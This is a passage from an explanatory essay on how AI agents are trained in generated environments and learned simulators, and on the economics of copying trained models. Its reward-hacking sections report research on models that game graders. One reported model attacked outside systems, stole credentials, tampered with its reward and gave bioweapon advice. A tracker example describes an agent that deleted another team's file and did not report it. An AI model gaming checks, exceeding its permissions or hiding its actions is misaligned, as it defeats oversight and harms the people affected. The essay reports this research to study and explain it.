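EnvFactory used only 85 environments, with 842 tools between them, and 2,575 training examples. It improved models in the Qwen3 series by up to 15 per cent on a test of calling software functions, 6 per cent on tests that involve a conversation with a user, and 8.6 per cent on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real tools. It outperformed rival collections that often had about five times as many environments. Returns were already diminishing as the collection grew from 50 environments to 75 and then 85. The rival collections also differ in how they write tasks and train the model, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from more careful checking.

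*RLVE* isolates one aspect of quality, which is how well the difficulty of the problems suits the model. Each of its environments has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list to sort, and the software makes the problems harder once the model solves 90 per cent of the hardest current ones. Zeng and colleagues compared this with drawing problems at random from levels 0 to 20 in the same 256 environments. The random version did worse for all four models, even though it covered every level that the adaptive version had reached, which ranged from 0 to 12. Many of its problems were too easy or too hard to produce the mixture of passes and fails that GRPO needs.

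Variety can also make up for a smaller quantity of data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 25,000 real problems from programming contests with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems covering four kinds of exercise. The model trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics tests, although neither set was meant to teach mathematics. It also solved more coding problems at least once in ten attempts. The two sets differ in content as well as variety, so this is weaker evidence that variety helps than the nested collections in *RLVE* provide.

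Some kinds of variety are more useful than others. One company founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and a researcher wanted tasks that build on common skills rather than unrelated ones. BabyAI shows that adding an environment can even do harm. Taken together, the experiments support adding environments as long as each one works, suits the model's level and requires something the others don't, which would rule out a thousand near-copies of one shop.

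Developers may not need much transfer if they can add an environment for every kind of work they care about. Xi and colleagues found little to prevent this. After a model trained in WebShop went on to train in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 there, slightly more than a model trained only in TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, also worked well, although the models forgot more of AlfWorld and SearchQA over a long sequence. A model could therefore become broadly capable by practising nearly every kind of work, even if it generalises poorly from each environment. This approach uses many more samples than a person would need, and it covers only the work that developers have thought to build environments for.

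### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

Even an environment that closely resembles real work can teach the wrong thing if its grader accepts bad solutions. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

One flaw they described affects bug-fixing tasks made from code repositories, where the stored history may still contain the real fix. A model can find that fix, copy it and pass every test, but at a real company nobody would have fixed the bug yet. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information that the task's designers did not intend it to have and that would not exist in the situation the task imitates.

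A rare trick of this kind can become common quickly. Suppose a model fixes a hard bug honestly in 2 per cent of its ordinary attempts, and in 1 per cent of all attempts it looks up the answer, which always passes. In 10,000 attempts there are 100 successful cheats and 198 honest successes, so a third of the successes are cheats. The grader gives both the same reward. If the next version reproduced this mix of successful attempts, it would cheat a third of the time, and the version after that would cheat 96 per cent of the time. GRPO also increases the share of cheating, but in smaller steps.

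If the honest success rate were 50 per cent, cheats would make up only 2 per cent of first-round successes. Loopholes therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare.

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested what else such training changes (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, 2026). They put an Opus-class model through large-scale RL in 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run whose developers had made little effort to prevent cheating.

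The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training, and its behaviour changed well beyond those environments. The researchers placed it in simulations of recent security incidents:

- In the first, the instructions told it that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was a permitted target. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real.
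- In the second, it stole credentials, moved through a cluster of computers, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and attempted to take over the grader.
- In the third, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. It then attacked the site to get the answer key.

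In other tests, Hacker-Opus would tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. One of them writes that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything is wrong with the model.

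Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of loopholes. Looking for whatever the grader will accept works in every environment, since they all have graders, while each loophole is specific to one. The variety of environments that helps honest skills transfer may also help this strategy transfer.

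The later version also had much more RL than the earlier one, so comparing the two can't by itself isolate the effect of the loopholes. A better control would be a copy trained for as long in repaired versions of the same environments. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents. In a later assessment of such incidents, Anthropic writes that it had not expected misalignment this severe based on its checks before release, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misalignment.

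### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

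| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that covered the launch.

These rates measure behaviour but do not identify its cause. Faulty training environments are one possible cause, but there are others. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to cheat without demonstrating it. Cheating rose or fell depending on the documents.

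The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of those shown an empty record of their teammates' work cheated in the first round, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The difference persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record. A model's rate in 25 fixed scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in a team.

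A low rate can also have more than one explanation. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is unintended behaviour that scores well, from reward seeking, which is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model might notice a way to fake a test result but not use it because it expects another grader to catch it. In the tracker, it would look the same as a model that never considered cheating, but it might behave very differently where it expected no check. OpenAI reports that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward, without special prompting.

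Some cheating also goes unnoticed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the totals as lower bounds because the search may miss cases.

### Evidence from paid work

The most direct evidence about real work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published thirteen months later, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

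The index is harder to game than most of the benchmarks above, because an agent can't satisfy a client's brief by passing a set of automatic tests. The rise is therefore good evidence that models have become much better at complete pieces of work. It also suggests that some skills carry over from training environments to other work, unless those environments closely resembled the projects.

Training tasks may well resemble real freelance jobs. Barber and Denain found that labs were buying growing numbers of tasks based on spreadsheets, slides and other office work. A model that has practised making slides from a brief will do better on a freelance job that requires slides, and this is closer to the transfer between SearchQA and WebShop than to transfer to unfamiliar work.

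During those thirteen months, developers also adopted new pretrained models, used more compute for RL and gave agents better tools. Anthropic also reported improvements in vision, which matters for any project with drawings or video. The 41.3 per cent is for a high-effort setting, so part of it comes from letting the model work longer on each project. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 per cent in the same results, which don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 scored twice as high because of its environments or for one of these other reasons.

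A developer could measure how much generated environments help with real work by training several copies of one pretrained model with equal compute on different numbers of these environments, then testing each copy on the index with the same tools and effort. Zeng and colleagues used this design, but with small models and puzzles. Until someone does the same with large models and paid projects, the index can show that AI systems are improving at real work, but not how much of the improvement comes from generated practice.

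## Practice inside a learned simulator

Programmers can copy a shopping site because they can write down how it works. They have no such rules for how a towel folds in a robot's gripper or how a particular client will answer an email. But if they have records of past cases, they can use them to train a learned simulator, also called a world model. This network predicts what an environment will do next, so an agent can practise in it instead of in the real environment.

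In a coded environment, the rules T give the next state exactly. A learned simulator replaces them with an estimate:

ŝ_(t+1) = T̂(s_t, a_t)

Training adjusts T̂ until its predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. Developers usually train it to predict rewards as well. The agent can then practise extensively in the simulator after a modest amount of real experience, but it also learns the simulator's errors. These errors are harder to correct than a faulty line in a coded simulator because they are spread across the learned simulator's weights. They are usually worst in situations that the records hardly cover.

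### The training loop

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and software records each state, action, result and reward.
2. Developers train the simulator to predict the recorded results from the states and actions before them.
3. Starting from a recorded state, the agent chooses an action and the simulator predicts what follows. The agent responds to the prediction, and the two continue in this way for several steps.
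4. An RL algorithm changes the agent's weights to favour actions that led to high predicted rewards.
5. The improved agent returns to the real environment and reaches situations that the old records lack. The new records help to correct the simulator, and the loop starts again.

If the agent imagines 50 runs of five steps from each of 10,000 recorded steps, it gets 2.5 million steps of practice. The imagined steps let it work out more of what follows from the facts it has, as a chess player can study a position for hours without seeing another move. They add no new facts about the environment. Some systems learn from a fixed set of recordings and never return to the real environment, so they get no new data to correct their simulators.

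### Learning games from little or no live play

AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of a game, while the EfficientZero programs learn a simulator from the screen and search inside it. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a version that also revisits old recordings with its latest network, so the same real step can provide better training targets later.

A standard test allows 100,000 actions in each Atari game, which is a little under two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, so it beat the human score in at least half of the games. A few very high scores pulled up the mean. It still did badly in some games where rewards are rare and finding them takes long, planned exploration.

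Minecraft is much harder, since an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The researchers first trained a simulator on the video and the players' actions. They then trained it to predict what players do in each of 20 tasks and when players are rewarded. Finally, they froze the simulator and improved the agent through RL on play that the simulator generated.

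Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for a vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven episodes (0.7 per cent). No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the real game, but a competent player finds them far more often.

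The recordings amount to more than a year of full-time work, so Dreamer 4 still needed a lot of experience. Its advantage is that it never had to act in the real environment while half-trained, which could be dangerous with a robot. Such systems may also need less specially recorded data. When Hafner and colleagues trained the simulator on all the video but included the matching actions for only 100 hours of it, the simulator achieved 85 per cent of the benefit of having every action by one measure of image accuracy, and all of it by another. It therefore learned most of what it knew about the game from video alone, which is plentiful online.

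### A language model in place of a website

For agents that use websites, the simulator can be a language model that writes the next page. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, DreamGym. Its simulator is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on recorded sessions. Another language model first annotated each recorded step with an explanation of why the action led to that result, and the simulator learned to produce the explanation and then the next state. Each state is a short list of the buttons, links and text on the page instead of the site's full code.

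During practice, the simulator receives the agent's action, the session so far, the task and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about what the action would do, then writes the next page. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. If the agent completes a task on only some attempts, the same model also writes harder variants of that task.

Chen and colleagues compared this with GRPO in the original environments, using three agent models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The environments were WebShop, AlfWorld and a reduced version of WebArena, whose realistic websites are slow to run and hard to reset. The table shows the average success rates of the three models.

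| Training | Real steps used | WebShop | AlfWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded sessions | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO in the original environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO in the simulator only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulator first, then the original | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

On WebShop, an agent that practiced only in the simulator did almost as well as one trained on 80,000 real steps, and much better than it after adding 5,000 real steps. On AlfWorld, however, practice in the simulator alone did no better than imitating the recordings.

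On WebArena, training in the simulator nearly doubled the success rate, but from a very low base. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30 per cent, while its results table lists 9.1 to 14.5 per cent. Thirty per cent would fit as a relative improvement over the other methods. The test has 165 tasks, so the average gain over ordinary GRPO is eight or nine tasks. The evidence is still fairly good, since all three models improved with each of two RL algorithms.

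The zero in the table also undercounts real samples, because it leaves out the recorded sessions that trained the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested simulators trained on 2,000 to 40,000 recorded steps, and with 10,000 the agent passed 50 per cent on WebShop. That is about an eighth of the 80,000 steps used in live training, for a somewhat lower score. Public recordings cost the developer almost nothing, but someone had to visit the sites to make them.

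When a language model simulates software, as in Moonshot's simulated tools for Kimi K2, it can be a poor substitute. It may contradict what it wrote three turns earlier, whereas a database returns the same record every time. When Chen and colleagues removed the session history from DreamGym's simulator, its pages became much less consistent. When they removed the reasoning step, the simulator made up more facts and the agent's WebArena score fell from 13.3 to 7.3 per cent.

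A subtler problem is that a simulator that is given the goal can reward plausible actions instead of ones that work. In one sample session, the agent has to find the message attached to a change in a code project, and it clicks on a label showing the total number of changes. The simulator's reasoning describes this as "the intended action", and the simulator then generates a page as if the click had succeeded. A real site's response wouldn't depend on the agent's task, and clicking a label might do nothing.

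### Robots and cars

Learned simulators have also helped physical robots learn. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues ran an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged robot. The robot started on its back with no knowledge of how to move, and within about an hour it had learned to roll over, stand up and walk. It trained on its own recordings while it moved, and no engineer had built a simulation for it.

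Waymo is the largest current example. Its latest simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video. The simulator generates the camera and laser sensor data that a car would record, so engineers can create dangerous situations that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 200 million miles, which is strong evidence that software trained partly in simulation can work in traffic. But Waymo also trains on real driving, so the mileage doesn't show how much the learned simulator contributed.

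### Counting real and imagined samples

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses the original EfficientZero to show that comparing an AI's sample efficiency with a person's depends on what counts as a sample. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, the program would probably beat a novice who had played for as long. But it also imagines dozens of continuations for each real move. At 50 per move, it would imagine 5 million continuations over 100,000 moves, while a person who imagined one every second for two hours would reach 7,200.

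Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to leaving imagined games out of the count of a system's experience. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If someone proved that it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about AlphaZero. He also points out that people mostly stop attending to their surroundings while they replay or imagine something. Unlike a machine's rehearsal, theirs therefore replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

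The reply is that only real samples are scarce. An imagined game uses a little electricity, while a real sample may require a laboratory to make and test a new battery material, or a lawyer to review an analysis.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Someone asking whether their 100 hours of robot time is enough should count only real samples. Byrnes accepts this, and calls such methods helpful and important where data is limited and compute is plentiful. But comparing how much a network and a brain learn from each experience requires counting the imagined samples too. EfficientZero uses few real samples but many in total. It is therefore good evidence that compute can replace real practice in a small, predictable world, but not that machines have begun to learn as people do.

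The total would look better for machines if the brain also ran a great many fast, unconscious simulations. Byrnes finds that implausible.

### How simulator errors grow

In a long imagined run, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors can build up. Suppose that every step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by g. After k steps the error is

E_k = ε(1 + g + g² + … + g^(k−1)) = ε(g^k − 1)/(g − 1)

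If a learned simulator adds an error of ε = 0.01 at each step and multiplies the existing error by g = 1.1, the total error is 0.06 after five steps and 11.6 after fifty. If g is 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that long runs are dangerous unless the dynamics are contractive, meaning that differences shrink over time. A thermostat-controlled room is contractive because it drifts back towards the same temperature, but a stack of plates is not, because a small difference in position can make it fall.

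The same arithmetic applies to simulated websites. If 99 per cent of a simulator's pages are right and mistakes are independent, the chance of a session with no mistakes falls from 90 per cent over ten steps to 37 per cent over a hundred. DreamGym's sessions are typically about ten steps long, so its results don't show that the method would work for tasks as long as a day's office work.

Dreamer 4's simulator has a related weakness. It keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play in memory, and it sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory. People completed 14 of 16 simple tasks inside it, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator, but getting a diamond takes a skilled player more than a hundred times as long as those 9.6 seconds.

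### How agents exploit the errors

RL makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. The agent therefore encounters errors that raise its score more often than it would at random, which makes even accidental errors harder to tolerate. *RENEW* (2026) calls this the central vulnerability of training inside a learned simulator. It resembles reward hacking, except that the fault is in the predicted outcome rather than the grading.

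Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the agent is more likely to pick one that the simulator greatly overrates. Suppose every plan is actually worth zero, and the simulator's estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will appear to be worth about 1.5 and the best-looking of a thousand about 3.2, and the whole increase is error.

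David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in 2018 with a game based on *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible. Their agent trained in a learned simulator and found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. They then made the simulator's predictions more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on the trick. After this change, it survived for an average of 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

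*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a precise definition. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the true dynamics T, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The pair T and T̂ is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π)

The paper proves that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that change over time, every imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real world, unless it ranks all policies correctly or makes them all look equally good. Such a pair can exist even if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies. But the theorem proves only that the pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never find the pair. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any such mistake stays below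 a chosen size.

### Limiting the damage

The most common remedy is to use short horizons, where the agent starts from many recorded states and simulates only a few steps from each, rather than a whole task. Developers can also train several simulators and distrust any plan on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats such disagreement as a warning that a simulator is predicting beyond its data, but simulators trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way.

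An agent that replans after every real action has another safeguard, because it sees the true result of each action before choosing the next. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual rewards for such an agent as it swings a jointed pendulum upright. The differences were small over 30 test episodes, so exploitation is not inevitable in practice. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, but the task is simple and has smooth physics.

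As another precaution with Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues penalised the agent for straying too far from what human players do, which kept it in situations the recordings cover. They also trained the simulator's predictions on ordinary play rather than on clips chosen because the player succeeded. A simulator trained mostly on successes would tend to predict success whatever the agent did. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such methods help but none eliminates compounding errors.

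*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these errors by imagining a single action instead of a whole run. The method doesn't predict what would have happened after that action, so there is no simulator for the model to exploit. It is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is given the record of the model's earlier attempts at a task. The teacher proposes a better action at each point of the recorded session, and the model is trained to choose these actions without the record.

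On 749 software tasks, this raised the success rate from 5.3 to 51.4 per cent. A standard RL method reached 17.7 per cent with 9.6 times as many attempts. The model was tested on the same tasks it had practised, so some of this gain comes from memorising particular solutions. Even so, it needed far fewer real attempts, which suggests that developers should get what they can from recorded experience before they rely on a simulator for long runs.

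### The big world objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that any simulator can contain enough of the world. Their big world hypothesis, set out in a 2024 paper and quoted in the doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to act on a limited understanding.

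Faster computers won't necessarily change this, because they also make the world more complicated. Better sensors produce more detail to predict. According to the thesis, smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The world also comes to contain more capable agents, which are harder to simulate. Simulating a beginner at Go takes little more than random moves, whereas simulating AlphaZero takes a full model of how it plays.

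In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says a simulator would miss things such as the wear in a robot's motors and what another person is thinking. He calls any simulation of the world "microscopic". When the interviewer brings up self-driving companies that trained mainly in simulation, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build the simulator and then correct it each time it failed to match the road, since few problems justify such a team.

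The thesis contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They observe that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and argue that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If so, simulators should keep getting more accurate as they grow. But two models can represent courtrooms in the same way and still contain no information about what one judge had decided before the hearing. Convergence helps with what situations have in common, but the big world hypothesis is strongest for details like the judge's decision, which differ from one situation to the next.

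Javed does want agents to use simulators, but ones they learn from experience and correct as they go, without waiting for an engineer to notice a fault. An experiment in the thesis partly supports this. An agent controlling the heating and cooling of a building spent three hours gathering data, then planned with a learned simulator that it refitted every day. Over a year, it produced 31 per cent less carbon dioxide than a standard controller in one building, and came within 3 per cent of an agent that had practised for ten simulated years. In the other two buildings it did no better than the standard controller. All three buildings were detailed computer models, without the broken valves and open windows of a real office.

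The objection is therefore persuasive against a simulator meant to replace the real world permanently, but much weaker against one that covers a small part of the world for a short time and keeps receiving real data.

### Rehearsing a user's own work

Patel has proposed a simulator of this smaller kind, which he calls "dreaming" and describes as much more speculative than self-distillation. Coding assistants already have a command that summarises a long session. Patel imagines another, /dream, that would use a huge amount of compute to build training environments from what the model has seen of a user's work. The model would practise in them and update its weights. If this worked, he thinks it would be another way to turn compute into ability, alongside pretraining, RL and longer reasoning.

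Suppose a model has spent a week preparing invoices for a company. It has seen the accounting software, the usual suppliers and several corrections from the finance director. Overnight it could write a copy of the software, invent a thousand plausible invoices and practise on them until it rarely made the mistakes the director had corrected. This seems feasible, since models already build working copies of office software.

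The director is much harder to simulate. If she has rejected two invoices without giving a reason, the model has to guess her rule, and if it guesses wrong, more practice will only make its mistake more consistent. It could learn her reason by asking her the next morning, but not by practicing more.

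## Learning a skill once and copying it

Training a model on a thousand practice invoices is expensive if only one finance director benefits. The expense is easier to justify when thousands of companies need the same skill, because the developer pays for the practice only once. Greenblatt calls this "learn once, deploy many". After one model learns a skill, any number of machines can run copies of its weights, and each copy has the whole skill. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. At two bytes each, the 5 trillion weights of a frontier model take up 10 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk.

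Pooling adds to copying by letting the copies keep learning after deployment and combine their experience. With copying alone, every copy starts with the same knowledge, and nothing it does afterwards changes the weights.

Copying a trained model lets a developer afford less efficient training, but it doesn't improve sample efficiency. A model that needs 100,000 graded attempts to learn to check invoices needs them whether the developer runs one copy or a million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train them, because they would reach retirement age early in their education and, even if they finished, could work on only one project at a time. A model can get through the same reading, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

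### The cost of each use

Let D be the cost of the data, including environments and experts' time, and T the cost of training. If customers use the skill n times and each use costs r to run, the full cost per use is

(D + T)/n + r

In an invented example, teaching a model to check invoices costs $50 million and running it costs 50 cents an invoice. Over a billion invoices, the teaching adds 5 cents to each, for a total of 55 cents. Training a human clerk to do the same work costs $5,000, and each clerk earns $2 an invoice and checks 10,000 invoices before changing jobs. The training then adds 50 cents an invoice, for a total of $2.50.

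| Invoices checked | Teaching cost per invoice | Total with the model | Total with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $500 | $500.50 | $2.50 |
| 1 million | $50 | $50.50 | $2.50 |
| 25 million | $2 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $1 | $2.50 |
| 1 billion | $0.05 | $0.55 | $2.50 |

If h is the cost per use with trained people, the model breaks even at

n* = (D + T)/(h − r)

In the example, that is 25 million invoices, or the work of 2,500 clerks. If running the model cost $2 an invoice, the same as a clerk's pay, it would break even at 100 million invoices, when training the clerks would also cost $50 million. If running it cost more than $2.50 an invoice, it would never break even.

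The result reverses for a skill that only one firm needs. A firm with 100,000 invoices can train ten clerks for $50,000, while teaching the model costs $50 million. For the model to compete with the clerks on cost, teaching it would have to cost no more than $200,000. If the cost of teaching rises in proportion to the number of samples, the model would have to learn from 1/250 as many samples. With a billion invoices, the developer could spend $2 billion on teaching the model and still match the clerks on cost.

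Large developers can afford $50 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the invented skill would cost about half a per cent of that. The harder problem is that a developer has to guess n before spending the money.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses a similar cost function to work out when a firm should give a task to an AI system, taking the number of deployments as given. The paper stresses that running costs don't disappear, and it adds a penalty for the risk of errors, broken rules and a damaged reputation. With that penalty, a system that is cheaper to run can still cost more than an employee.

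### Hinton's comparison of weights and sentences

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), attributes the advantage to the separation of software from hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise manufacturing, but different machines can run exactly the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. A low-power analogue device could instead learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, as biology does, but its knowledge would be lost when it failed. It could pass that knowledge on only by having a newer device imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

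He quantifies the difference in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*. When copies of a model with a trillion weights share what they have learned, they exchange about a trillion bits. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, and people convey about ten bits a second at best. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 3,200 years of nonstop talking.

These figures measure how much the copies can transmit, which may be far more than they have learned. If each of a thousand copies attempts a task and gets one pass-or-fail grade, the grades contain at most 1,000 bits of information in total, however many numbers the copies exchange.

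Hinton argues that copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Each machine running the same weights has everything the model has already learned, and copies that have looked at different data can learn more by averaging their weight changes. He credits this sharing for chatbots learning thousands of times more than any one person. He expects it to matter even more for agents that act in the real world, because they have to wait for people to reply and can't speed up their experience.

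However, his contrast with human education holds only for copying. People can reproduce a textbook cheaply, but every reader still has to study it for months to acquire the skill, whereas a new copy of a model already has the skill.

### Why copying can bring increasing returns

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The 2025 economics paper *Evolving the Productivity Equation* applies the term to trained models, but notes that their owners can still restrict access. A recipe is also non-rival, but a cook has to learn to follow it, while a copy of a trained model already has the skill.

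*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each area of use, and a low cost for running it. It cites an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. The average cost falls as more people use the model, and falls further when several industries use the same pretrained model.

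Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a stronger claim in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, published in 2025. They argue that doubling the compute for both training and running AI systems can more than double the output. Let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for running it. They assume that:

- With T fixed, doubling I doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies.
- A developer can divide T by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying I by x^c, where c is a positive constant.

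Choosing x = T reduces the training term to 1 and leaves output proportional to

I · T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Erdil and Besiroglu think c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, output would quadruple, because running more copies would double it and making each copy better would double it again. Human economies also get increasing returns from research, but they can't copy a trained worker.

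The calculation assumes that prices don't change as output grows. It also relies on a trade-off between training and running that usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the trade-off only needs to hold while T and I grow roughly in step. Even then, they expect it to break down eventually, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute.

For a particular skill, the main limit is likely to be the supply of practice. More training compute makes a better invoice checker only if the developer has enough varied invoices and a grader that marks them correctly. If the model learns nothing from the extra training, c is close to zero, and doubling all the compute only doubles the output.

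### Skills that go out of date

A skill's lifetime limits how many times anyone can use it. If companies send the model 100 million invoices a year, the model breaks even after three months. If tax rules changed every month and the developer had to spend the full $50 million each time, the model would never become cheaper than the clerks.

Most changes don't require retraining the model from scratch. Teaching it one new rule might cost $1 million, and that cost is the same for ten copies as for ten million, while every clerk has to learn the rule separately. Copying therefore suits widely used skills that need frequent small updates. It helps less when a change is so recent that there are hardly any examples to learn from, because no copy can learn the change until there are more.

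A model's weights can go out of date faster than the skill they were trained for. Korinek and Vipra listed the best models from four leading labs in November 2024, and all four labs had released or updated theirs within the previous three months. A developer that replaces its model has to train the same skill into the new weights, though it can reuse the old data and environments.

### Skills that differ by customer

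Suppose that the billion invoices come from 10,000 companies, each with its own approval rules. Let F be the shared cost of teaching the general skill, N the total number of uses, S the extra cost of adapting the model to one company and m the number of uses at that company. The cost per use becomes

F/N + S/m + r

With 100,000 invoices per company, an adaptation cost of $20,000 per company adds 20 cents per invoice, for a total of 75 cents. An adaptation cost of $200,000 adds $2 per invoice, and the total of $2.55 is slightly more than the clerks cost. Signing up more companies lowers only the shared part of the cost per invoice.

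Sample efficiency matters again here because the cost of adapting the model depends on how much it can learn from one company's records. Korinek and Vipra point out that companies often already have suitable data, such as a healthcare provider's records of past treatment. The developer could also avoid retraining by giving each copy a written guide to the company's rules. This works well if someone can write the rules down, but each copy has to process the guide in every session, which raises the running cost.

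Patel describes the labs' bet on office work in similar terms. Many of the tasks that accountants and analysts do are common enough that training on them directly is worth the expense for developers. He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, involve daily problems far from anything in the training data, and he expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now.

### Errors that every copy inherits

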